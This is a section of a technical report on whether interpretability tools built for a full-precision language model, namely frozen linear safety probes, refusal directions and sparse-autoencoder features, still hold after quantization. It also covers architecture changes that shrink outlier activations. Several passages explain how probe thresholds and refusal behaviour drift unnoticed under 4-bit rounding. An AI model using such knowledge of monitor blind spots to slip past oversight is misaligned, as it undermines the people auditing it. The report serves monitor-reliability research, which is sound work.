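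The batch-size results fit this account. The noise there had no consistent direction, and it was generally larger where the activations vary more, so it also affected directions that the probes use. The probes kept working because their scores were usually far enough from the threshold that the noise didn't change their verdicts. Noise changes the model's choice of next token much more easily, because two tokens are often nearly tied. In bf16, that choice changed 15 times as often as the probes' verdicts at the prompt.

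Weight quantization differs in that the errors in the weights are the same for every input, so any error left after cancellation can shift all scores together. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured such a shift by projecting activations onto the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that governs whether a model refuses a request. This projection is in effect a linear probe's score.

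In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding lowered the projection by 0.80 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.87. The projection fell by 0.36 when the rounding error was halved and by 2.16 when it was doubled, and it rose by 0.13 when the sign of every error was reversed. One random error of the same size lowered it by 0.66, so even an unstructured error can shift the scores if it is the same for every input. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shift was only +0.13.

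The model's behaviour depended more on the exact pattern of the error. When given the start of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen model continued into harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original. Six random errors of the same size changed this rate by only 0.4 points on average. Kaya did not use the projection as a detector, so it is unclear how many verdicts the shift would change. But this kind of shift does not show up in AUC, which is a reason to check the threshold again after quantization.

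The direction itself moves little. Varshney computed the refusal direction as a difference in means, before and after simulated rounding of the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 at 4 bits. To judge such a number, one has to know how well two estimates from the same model agree. With n examples per class in each full sample, two halves of the sample agree on average to about

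1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here d is the number of coordinates, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation of a coordinate. With 89 examples per class, the formula gives 0.982, and the measured agreement inside the 4-bit model was 0.980. The cosine of 0.965 is far enough below these values to show that the direction rotated. However, a frozen probe along the old direction still captures 96.5% of the new difference between the class averages, which helps explain why AUC hardly changes.

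Studies of steering find similar stability. In *Steering Under Compression* (2026), steering directions re-extracted after quantization had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the originals at INT8, and 0.945 to 0.990 at NF4. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering fitted on the full-precision model removed 88 to 92% of the quantized model's toxic output, the same range as steering fitted on the quantized model.

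The cancellation argument is weakest for activations rounded to very few bits. Without rotation, a wide rounding step rounds most of the small values to zero, so the errors depend on the signal. A probe that reads the rounded vector loses everything those values contributed to its score. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that when they rounded activations without rotating them, this rounding to zero accounted for all the damage to the model's ability to retrieve information from its prompt. Probes should therefore do better on rotated models, but this still needs to be tested.

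### What remains untested

None of these frozen-probe studies includes 4-bit activations, although developers already evaluate models with them for deployment. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that averaged 78.2 on eleven tasks with 4-bit weights and activations in its expert layers, compared with 79.0 in an 8-bit format. The small difference suggests that the model kept most of its abilities, but probes may depend on information that these tasks do not measure.

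The largest model in the frozen-probe tests has 7 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that using a 4-bit base model did not affect the AUC of lie detectors at 8 or 70 billion parameters, but this was a check on a training setup and did not test whether an existing probe keeps working after the model changes. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes directly on three 4-bit models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 when the best layer was chosen for each model and dataset. The information is still readable at 4 bits, so retraining is an option if a frozen probe fails.

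These studies also didn't test long agent transcripts. Duan's probes read one token of a single prompt, and the batch-size study stopped after 20 generated tokens, when the share of changed verdicts was still rising. An agent may produce tens of thousands of tokens, and one different token early on can lead it to take different actions. Averaging a probe's scores over tokens reduces independent errors, but taking the maximum picks out the largest one. Among 10,000 independent, normally distributed errors, the largest is typically almost four standard deviations above zero, so a threshold set on short prompts could produce many more false alarms on long transcripts.

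## Do dictionary features survive quantization?

In one study of two small models, nearly all sparse autoencoder features survived when the models' weights were rounded to 8 bits. About half to two thirds survived at 6 bits, and fewer than one in six at 4 bits. The study used simple rounding, which is cruder than the methods most people use at 4 bits.

### One dictionary, two copies of the model

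In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through a full-precision model and a quantized copy, and applied the same published autoencoder to both. Duan counts a feature as surviving if its activations in the two models have a correlation above 0.9, degraded if the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. Duan rounded only the weights, using one scale for all the weights that feed the same output coordinate.

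| Bits | Pythia-70M: survived | Damaged | Perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Damaged | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +18% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46% |

At 6 bits or more, almost every feature that fails the test is blurred rather than lost. The survival rate depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95.

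Survival rates depend even more on the layer. The Pythia figures are for layer 4, but at layer 2 of the same 6-bit model, 99.95% of features survived. A survival rate from one layer is therefore weak evidence about the whole model.

The percentages also leave out features that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer. Duan's test covered 5,688 of Pythia's 32,768 features and 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384. A feature for something rare in Wikipedia text, such as a request for help with a crime, would probably not have been tested.

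### Weak features go first

A simple model explains most of the pattern. Suppose rounding adds independent noise to a feature, and the noise is N times as large as the feature's own standard deviation. The correlation is then

r = 1 / √(1 + N²)

which stays above 0.9 as long as N is below 0.48. Each bit removed roughly doubles N. If N is 0.1 at 8 bits, the correlations from 8 down to 4 bits are 0.995, 0.98, 0.93, 0.76 and 0.48. The averages Duan measured in Gemma are close to this: 0.97, 0.94, 0.89, 0.76 and 0.49.

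In this model, a feature with a weak signal fails first because the same noise is larger relative to it. Duan found this pattern at 6 bits. Among the quarter of features with the lowest peak activation, 13% survived in Pythia and 5% in Gemma, compared with 96% and 92% among the quarter with the highest peaks. A classifier that used only four statistics from the full-precision model predicted survival with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma, so one can estimate which features are at risk before quantizing. Features that fire often failed more than rare ones.

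Duan also compared rounding with pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. Removing 16 to 18% of the weights raised perplexity about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the Gemma features that failed under either method, 79% failed under both, compared with about 37% if the two sets were unrelated. Pruning made more features fail (61% against 49%), and nearly every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. Which features fail therefore seems to depend on the features themselves rather than on how the weights are changed.

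### When perplexity improves and features degrade

Rounding to 7 bits improved Gemma's perplexity by 5.6% but degraded 18.7% of its features. The improvement recurred in five random subsets of the text, so it was not a fluke of the sample. With a longer context, even rounding to 6 bits lowered perplexity, by 3.5%, although only half the features survived.

Duan's baseline is a problem, however, because the full-precision Gemma had a perplexity of 459 with short contexts and 46 with long ones. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model on the same dataset, with a beginning-of-sequence token in front of each text. If Duan omitted that token, the omission could explain much of the gap. Owen and colleagues found that without it, Gemma-2-2B predicts text worse and has no massive activations, so Duan may have tested the model in an unusual state. A model that predicts this badly can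 improve by accident when its weights change. The Pythia results are less striking but easier to trust. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by only 2.3% while 13.7% of features degraded.

Outputs can also hide internal damage because other parts of the model compensate for it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. They used a deliberately poor rounding to 4 bits on ten of these heads in Pythia-410M. The heads' direct support for the right name fell by 1.70 logits (the units of the model's raw output scores), but the model's preference for that name fell by only 0.54. Other heads that normally lower the right name's score lowered it less, and the remaining components also compensated.

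This repair gets weaker as models grow. When Gupta and colleagues switched off enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of support, the 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. Output scores may therefore hide less damage in large models than in the small ones Duan tested.

### Why another analysis looks more optimistic

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that existing dictionaries work about as well on quantized Gemma 3 models as on the originals. It uses the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

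| Model | FVU, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Rise in prediction loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42% | 0.41% | 0.44% | 2.7% |

At 8 bits this result agrees with Duan. At 4 bits the two results seem to conflict, but they measure different things. FVU compares the quantized model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of that same activation. If a dictionary has one feature per coordinate, and the activation is (3, 1) in the original model and (3, 0) in the quantized one, the dictionary reconstructs both perfectly. FVU is therefore zero in both cases, even though the second feature is no longer active in the quantized model.

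The post's own check suggests that quantization changed the feature values. Quantization moved the activations by 1.10 to 1.87 times the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the feature values had stayed the same, the reconstructions would have too, and FVU would probably have at least doubled. FVU barely rose, so the feature values must have changed with the activations. The post acknowledges that it did not compare individual features.

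Massive activations probably also make these scores look too good. Delisle and Tan measured an FVU of 5 to 26% for dictionaries on Gemma 3 when they excluded start and end tokens. The post's FVU of 0.4% suggests that its test included those tokens.

FVU can also fall when a model is no longer intact. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new autoencoders on pruned copies of Gemma 3 1B. FVU was 28.5% with half the weights removed, compared with 36.7% for the intact model.

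The two studies also used different quantizers. The post used LLM.int8(), which keeps outlier coordinates in 16 bits, and NF4, which gives each block of 64 weights its own scale. In Duan's Gemma experiment, thousands of weights share one scale. On the same measure, Duan's 4-bit rounding raised Gemma's prediction loss by about 6%, compared with 2.0 to 2.7% in the post. NF4 would probably preserve more than the 12% of features that survived in Duan's table, and larger models may also tolerate rounding better, but neither study measured this.

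### What rounding the activations does to features

Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations instead of weights, at one layer, and used dictionaries for four model families to measure the effect on features. Rounding to 4 bits lowered feature activations by a net 2.3% of their normal scale, while random noise of the same size raised them by 2.2%.

Rounding small values to zero reduces feature activity because it removes part of what the features respond to. Random noise increases feature activity. It pushes an inactive feature up as often as down, but a feature can't go below zero, so only the upward pushes have an effect.

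They then tested whether the changed features affect the model's predictions by restoring some of them to their full-precision values or setting them to zero. The table gives the ratio of the resulting perplexity to the rounded model's, so values below 1 are an improvement.

| Number of features | Most damaged, restored | Random, restored | Most damaged, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.72 |
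| 512 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 2.25 |
| 2,048 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 2.64 |

Setting the most damaged features to zero made things worse, so they still carried useful information after rounding. Restoring them helped far more than restoring random ones. The most damaged features here are mostly the most active ones, which seems to contradict Duan because the two studies measure damage differently. A feature that drops from 100 to 90 changes more than one that drops from 1 to 0, but it keeps a high correlation, while the smaller feature is lost entirely.

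Overall similarity scores did not reveal the damage. In one setting, rounding increased perplexity by a factor of more than seven million, but centred kernel alignment, a common measure of how similar two sets of activations are, was still 0.916 out of 1.

### Are outliers to blame?

Outlier weights widen the step in simple rounding and so could blur the features, but an estimate from Duan's figures suggests that most of the noise would have been there without them. The typical rounding error is the step size divided by √12. The cosine similarity between Gemma's original and 4-bit weights was 0.98, which implies an error of about 20% of the weights' root-mean-square and a crest factor (peak divided by root-mean-square) of about 4.9. Normally distributed weights would have a crest factor of 3.6 to 4. The outliers therefore widened the average step by roughly a quarter to a third, equivalent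 to losing less than half a bit of precision.

Activation outliers can increase the quantization error in a dictionary feature even when only the weights are rounded, because each weight's rounding error is multiplied by the activation it meets. If an outlier dimension has the same large value on every token, the resulting error is constant too. It shifts the feature's values without adding noise, so the correlation between those values before and after quantization is largely unaffected.

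Two common methods are designed to limit these errors. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights step by step and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error in the layer's output on sample text. AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large activations before rounding, so that they lose less precision. Duan did not test how either method affects features. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested both methods, but measured only model performance. With 4-bit weights, Pythia-1.4B's perplexity rose from 19.7 to 20.1 with GPTQ and 20.5 with AWQ. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy at looking up a value in the prompt stayed at 48% with GPTQ and fell to 38% with AWQ.

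GPTQ and AWQ would probably preserve more features than simple rounding, since they leave less error in each layer's output. But I expect them to help least with weak features, which were the most at risk in Duan's study. GPTQ minimises squared error, to which large activations contribute most, and AWQ explicitly favours the weights that multiply large activations. Running Duan's test on GPTQ and AWQ models would show whether this is right.

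### Explanations and rare knowledge

Other interpretability methods also show stable summaries but unstable details. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted neurons that stay near zero on all inputs. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.4% at both 16 and 4 bits. But the number of neurons that contribute strongly to predictions fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B and rose from 966 to 1,104 in the smaller Phi-2. Even an unchanged count would not show that the same neurons are involved.

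In image classifiers, the effect of quantization on explanations depends heavily on the architecture. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) used LIME, which changes parts of an image to find out which ones affect the prediction. After the weights were rounded to 8 bits, LIME's importance maps had a correlation of 0.987 with the originals in DenseNet161 but only 0.228 in EfficientNet-B0, which still classified images competitively. Quantization does less damage to the explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that it lowered their quality by at most 4.4%.

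Models lose rare knowledge more easily when quantized. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 quantized models on 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20 to 67% fewer correct definitions than before quantization, though they could usually still use the words in a sentence. One model no longer recognised "dirge" as a word when asked to define it, but wrote about taking a dirge through Europe. A common 4-bit format caused no such loss in models with at least a billion parameters.

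Perplexity was again a poor predictor of how many definitions a model lost. It rose by 47.6% in a model that lost 43.6% of its definitions, and by 44.7% in one that lost 3.6%.

This can be consistent with Duan's finding that rare features are not especially fragile, because a rare word is not the same as a rare feature. A definition probably depends on many features. If it needs ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving, all ten survive only 35% of the time. Rare knowledge also doesn't always suffer more than common knowledge. Singh and colleagues cite a study of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in which compression hurt performance on questions about popular subjects more than on questions about obscure ones.

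### Why probes can stay accurate

In Duan's monitor study, 4-bit quantization barely changed how well probes rank inputs. One reason for the contrast is that the study used better quantizers than the plain 4-bit rounding that left so few features intact.

Averaging also makes a probe less sensitive to noise in individual features. A feature that has a correlation of 0.7 with its original value contains about as much noise as signal. If a probe adds up 25 such features that all respond to the same property, and their noise is independent, the combined noise is a fifth as large as the signal, and the probe's score has a correlation of 0.98 with its original value. The probe would hardly change, even though all 25 features would count as degraded.

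Probes also tend to read strong signals, because researchers choose properties that a probe can detect well, whereas a dictionary contains thousands of weak features. AUC is also less sensitive to noise than correlation, but this can't be the whole explanation. If both classes have normally distributed scores and the AUC starts at 0.98, enough noise to lower the correlation to 0.9 would reduce the AUC to about 0.94. The median drop for probes was at most 0.006 under every quantization method, so most probe scores must have changed much less than a feature at Duan's cutoff.

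### Auditing one model and serving another

An auditor may use a dictionary to study a full-precision model that its developer then serves at 4 bits. A finding that depends on one weak feature may not hold for the served model, even if benchmark scores and reconstruction error look the same. A finding supported by a probe or by many features together is more likely to hold.

An auditor can check this directly by running the same text through both models and, for each feature the audit relied on, correlating its activations in one model with those in the other. This needs no labels and only five running sums per feature. The text should include many cases where those features fire, because ordinary text may contain almost none. A high correlation can hide a shift or a change of scale, so the auditor should also run the regression that Varshney recommends for probes.

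Probe thresholds need to be checked separately, because the false-positive rate can rise even when AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst case, the probe flagged 15% of harmless prompts, although AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every main test. Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels. The updated models were new releases, not quantized copies, but thresholds need the same check after quantization.

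These checks reveal little about how the served model behaves, even if the monitor passes them all. Varshney cites a study in which 4-bit rounding lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points while preserving output quality, so an audit of refusals has to test the quantized model itself.

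## Do models designed to avoid outliers remove the problem?

Several design changes shrink massive activations by a factor of ten or more without making the model worse at predicting text. Outlier dimensions are harder to remove, and they remain in some models that have no massive activations. Researchers rarely make these changes for interpretability, so any benefit for probes and dictionaries is a by-product. Su, Zhang and colleagues list the main motives as stable training, low-precision deployment and better use of the model's capacity.

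### A softmax that can assign almost no weight

An attention head's weights sum to one, so a head with nothing to add needs a sink token to attend to. *Quantizable Transformers*, the 2023 paper that made this argument, proposes a clipped softmax. It stretches each softmax weight p from the range between 0 and 1 to a slightly wider range, from a to b, and clips the result:

new weight = clip(a + (b − a) · p, 0, 1)

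With a = −0.03 and b = 1, a weight of 0.02 becomes −0.009, which clipping sets to zero. An ordinary softmax never quite reaches zero, so training a head to add nothing keeps pushing the sink's score further above the others, which encourages large activations.

A simpler change adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

weight of token j = exp(zⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(zₖ))

Here z is a token's score. If a head can attend to three tokens and each has a score of −3, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. The changed version gives each 0.04, so the weights add up to only 0.13 and the head outputs very little.

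In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that a method built on this softmax lowered the largest activation by an average of 82% in three models. The models had attention residuals, in which each layer uses a second softmax to set how much it takes from each earlier layer. Adding attention residuals had enlarged the outliers, and the method changed both softmaxes, so the result provides little evidence about standard models.

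OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned version of the same idea. They replace the 1 with exp(b), which equals 1 when b = 0. Each head learns its own b, called a sink logit. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes b as the score of an extra token whose share of attention is discarded without rescaling the other weights.

### Gated attention

A gate multiplies each entry of the attention output y by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token's vector x:

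gated output = σ(Wx) ⊙ y

Here W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. Alibaba's Qwen team studied this gate in 2025 and then used it in its Qwen3-Next model. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites the team's result that the gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Kim and colleagues measured how the gate affects activations by comparing models with and without it. They used a public pair of 1-billion-parameter Qwen models and trained a similar pair of Pythia-410M models themselves. The table also includes results from the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues and from a 2-billion-parameter model in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

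| Model | Largest activation, no gate | With gate | Prediction quality, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1B | 17,536 | 378 | – | – |
| Pythia-410M (average in the worst layer) | 643 | 157 | Perplexity 29.5 | 28.0 |
| 7B, Sun and colleagues | 3,818 | 202 | Perplexity 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 2B, Qiu and colleagues | 6,000 | 2,800 | Loss 1.964 | 1.957 |

The gate slightly improved prediction wherever the studies measured it. Extra parameters don't explain the improvement in the Pythia pair, because Kim and colleagues narrowed the gated model's feed-forward layers to compensate. The gated model also averaged 46.1% on eight tasks, compared with 45.0% for the ungated model.

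The last row shows that a gate doesn't guarantee small activations. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of what remains to outlier dimensions, which the gate does not target.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one gate value per token, shared by all heads, left a sink ratio of 31%, compared with 6% when each head had its own value, so heads evidently need to switch off separately. A gate that depended only on the token's position or its original embedding did about as badly as the fixed gates described earlier.

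Kim and colleagues also offer a reason why the gate reduces massive activations as well as attention sinks. In the ungated Pythia model, the gradient reaching the first token's value vector was 25 times the average for other tokens, compared with about 6 times in the gated model. This fits the account that massive activations develop to damp the gradients a sink receives, but the experiment does not show that the weaker gradient kept the activations small.

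Gated models still have weak sinks. When Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text token three quarters of the way through a text, it was the strongest sink in 99% of cases with the gate and 95% without. But later tokens gave it much less attention with the gate, an average of 0.09 instead of 0.24, where 1 would mean all attention from every position.

### Why gpt-oss still has massive activations

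A learned sink logit should remove the need for ordinary tokens to act as sinks. But the survey of open models described earlier found a value above 40,000 in GPT-OSS-20B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found both a massive activation and middle-layer sinks on the model's first token. Qiu and colleagues report that gpt-oss has no massive activations, but their evidence is less convincing because they rely on a plot averaged over layers and give no maximum for the model.

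Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect that the sink logit is an incomplete substitute because it has no value vector. A head can use it to add less to the residual stream, but not to add a constant, so the model may still use the first token for that. This would explain why the small GPT-2 model mentioned earlier, which had both an extra key and an extra value, developed no massive activations.

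Gated attention is evidence against this explanation, because a gate nearly eliminates massive activations in some models even though it cannot add a constant either. Another possible explanation is that many heads make little use of the sink logit. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a test of gpt-oss-style sink logits, the learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the sink logit out of its final design partly for this reason. The test measured attention but not the size of activations, so the cause in gpt-oss is still uncertain.

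Attention patterns are also a poor guide to outliers in gpt-oss. The model alternates between layers with full attention and layers where each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token leaves the window, it receives no attention in the windowed layers, however large its activation is. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) therefore tests gpt-oss only at full-attention layers. The residual stream still carries the massive activation through the windowed layers, so a researcher should check the lengths of its vectors directly.

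### Changing the normalization

RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its root-mean-square, so one large coordinate shrinks all the others. Qiu and colleagues argue that models develop outlier dimensions to produce this effect. In a model they trained, one such dimension had a learned gain as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. The small gain removes most of the large value after it has scaled down the rest of the vector.

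Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates, one with the value 60 and the others with variance 1. Its root-mean-square is about 1.37:

| | Outlier | Typical other coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 60 | 1 |
| After dividing by the root-mean-square | 43.8 | 0.73 |
| After gains of 0.004 and 1 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

A probe on the residual stream would receive this outlier at full size, but a probe that reads the vector after the gains would receive almost none of it.

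Simply capping the large values harms training, as expected if they are useful. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100 or less during training, the 2-billion-parameter model diverged. A cap of 1,000 raised its loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. With gated attention, the model could train even with a cap of 10, reaching a loss of 1.960.

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a bounded function, tanh, applied to each coordinate separately, so one coordinate can no longer shrink the others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no harm to performance at 7 billion parameters, but another study found otherwise. In its 2-billion-parameter model, DynamicTanh reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, or about 29% higher perplexity.

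The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues' DynamicTanh model converged only at 0.0005, while their normal model used 0.0043. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained both models at 0.0003. At that rate DynamicTanh is stable, but the normal model cannot benefit from a higher rate. Adding gates to the attention output and after each tanh brought the smaller model's loss back down to 1.969, and its largest activation was only 53.

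Another option is to keep RMSNorm and add a second normalization at the output of each block. This worked well in the 7-billion-parameter model, but it does not always prevent large activations. Google's Gemma 3 models also normalize block outputs, yet Gemma3-27B-it had the largest activation in the survey of open models. The learned gains of the extra normalization can enlarge its output again.

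Qiu and colleagues propose two remedies for outlier dimensions. PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor just before RMSNorm, so the residual stream can hold a small value that the factor then enlarges. GatedNorm adds a small gate after RMSNorm, which lets the model scale coordinates down directly. In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, and GatedNorm lowered it to 430. Both also lowered the loss slightly.

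They then tested mixture-of-experts models with about 24 billion parameters, all with gated attention. These are average scores on eleven benchmarks:

| Addition | 16 bits | 4-bit weights and activations | 4 bits with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| PreAffine | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

PreAffine reduced the outliers visible in the residual stream, but the model lost more accuracy at 4 bits with it than without it. The outliers had moved into the normalization, where they still affect the input to the next layer. With GatedNorm, the older SmoothQuant correction added only 0.1 points, so it was nearly unnecessary for rounding.

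### Different optimizers

Adam is the likely reason outliers line up with single coordinates, so another option is to change the optimizer. *From Attention to Activation* proposes OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's scaling in rotated coordinates so that no coordinate of the model gets special treatment.

This may help interpretability less than it seems to. An optimizer of this kind removes the reason for concentrating a large value in one coordinate, but attention heads could still benefit from a first token with a very long vector. Such a vector would still dominate PC1 even if kurtosis and the crest factor were low, as a massive activation does after rotation.

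Adjusting Adam's settings does not help much either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied β₂, which controls how long past gradients influence Adam's updates. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 halved the largest activation to 1,855 but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. Avoiding outliers doesn't require a different optimizer, since Qiu and colleagues trained their gated models with Adam.

### Sinks and massive activations can be separated

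The experiments described earlier included models with strong sinks and small activations, and models with weak sinks and large activations. The table adds more cases. The first three rows are variants of the 7-billion-parameter model. The last two come from *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which cites the gate result from earlier work and reports the other from its own small pilot.

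| Change | Attention to sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing block outputs, and block inputs only for queries and keys | Sink ratio 46% → 42% | 3,818 → 92 |
| Training on twice as much text | Sink ratio 46% → 63% | 3,818 → 1,848 |
| Training to predict only at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | Sink ratio 46% → 6% | 3,818 → 30,634 |
| Gate on the value vectors instead of the attention output | First token still gets 30% | 1,053 → 125 |
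| Attention residuals | Share on sinks 18% → 20% | 98 → 39 |

The last row conflicts with the finding by Luo, Dai and colleagues that attention residuals enlarge outliers. They added attention residuals to already trained models, which may explain the difference. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports another case in which sinks and large activations separate. Changing the attention mask to force a sink made sinks stronger than usual but made the activation vectors much shorter.

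For most of the problems in this report, outlier activations matter more than attention sinks. A token can receive a lot of attention without distorting a cosine similarity, an average or a reconstruction score, as long as its vector has a normal length. A model advertised as having "no attention sinks" may therefore still need the corrections, while one with strong sinks may not.

### Probes on gated models

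Kim and colleagues also compared how well linear probes work on the two Qwen-1B models. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the next token from the activations.

When trained on raw activations for one pass through the data, the probes did much worse on the ungated model than on the gated one in layers 8 to 28, where the ungated model has massive activations. In those layers, the ungated model's probes did worse than assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

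Kim and colleagues then standardized each coordinate and trained the probes again, which removed most of the gap. The rest, in layers 8 to 17, disappeared when they left out the first position. With a lower learning rate and up to five passes through the data, probes on the two models performed about equally well, even with the first position included.

The ungated model's activations therefore contained about as much linearly readable information about the next token as the gated model's, but it was harder to train probes to read it. We would expect this from the earlier argument that rescaling changes which classifier training finds but not which classifiers are possible. The result also means that standardizing the inputs achieves most of what a new architecture would, with almost no extra computation.

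The probe was hard to train because it had to choose among the whole vocabulary. A monitor usually makes a single yes-or-no decision, so the gap may be smaller for monitors. Kim and colleagues also didn't try training for longer on raw activations, so it is unclear whether that alone would have closed the gap.

### Registers in vision models

For dictionaries, the best evidence comes from vision. Darcet and colleagues (2024), whose work Delisle and Tan build on, found that vision transformers store intermediate results in the vectors of unimportant background patches, and that these vectors become very long. They added extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead. Jiang and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect without retraining by redirecting the output of the responsible neurons to a register.

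Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on image patches from DINOv2 in each condition. The last column gives the share of all features that recurred in another training run.

| DINOv2 | PC1 share | Longest vector relative to median | Reported FVU | Content FVU | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% | 25.3% |
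| 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

Training with registers has the same effect as the redirection of 50 neurons described earlier. It nearly closes the gap between the reported error and the content error, but content FVU is higher and only about half as many features recur. The content FVU values are not strictly comparable, because removing the long vectors also changes the variance outside PC1. The drop in recurrence isn't specific to registers, since PC1 bypass on the standard model also lowered recurrence, to 16.6%.

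There is little similar evidence for language models. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries for ten language models, none of which has gated attention or sink logits. *Qwen-Scope* includes dictionaries for Qwen3.5, a family with low maximum activations, but Delisle and Tan tested only its dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. Training dictionaries with the same settings on both models in the public Qwen-1B pair would be a direct test. For monitors, the closest evidence comes from the next-token probes above, and it does not show how a safety monitor would behave.

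### Which corrections still apply

Most corrections for outliers do little harm when they are unnecessary. A filter that drops vectors more than five times the median length removes nothing from DINOv2 with registers, where the longest vector is 1.7 times the median. Skipping the first position discards one ordinary token per text.

PC1 bypass needs more care. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, bypass changed the language model's loss by less than 0.002, and the share of the top 50 features that recurred fell from 96% to 92%. Bypass was nearly harmless there, but it brought no benefit. When no massive activation dominates PC1, the direction is more likely to carry ordinary content, and a dictionary trained with bypass would have no features for that content. Deleting PC1 from a probe's input without checking what it carries would be worse, because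 the probe could lose that content entirely.

Mean-centring and standardization remain useful, because outlier dimensions can persist without massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in Qwen3-Next, where the maximum was only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 was larger than all others across tokens. They also found outlier dimensions in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3.

A model's design is therefore a weak basis for choosing corrections. Even within one model, outliers can be a problem in some layers and not in others, and *Before Attention Sinks Form* reports that Qwen3.6 repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states. The layer's PC1 share and the ratio of its longest vector's length to the median length are a better guide. If both are low, one can skip bypass and filtering and keep only the centring.
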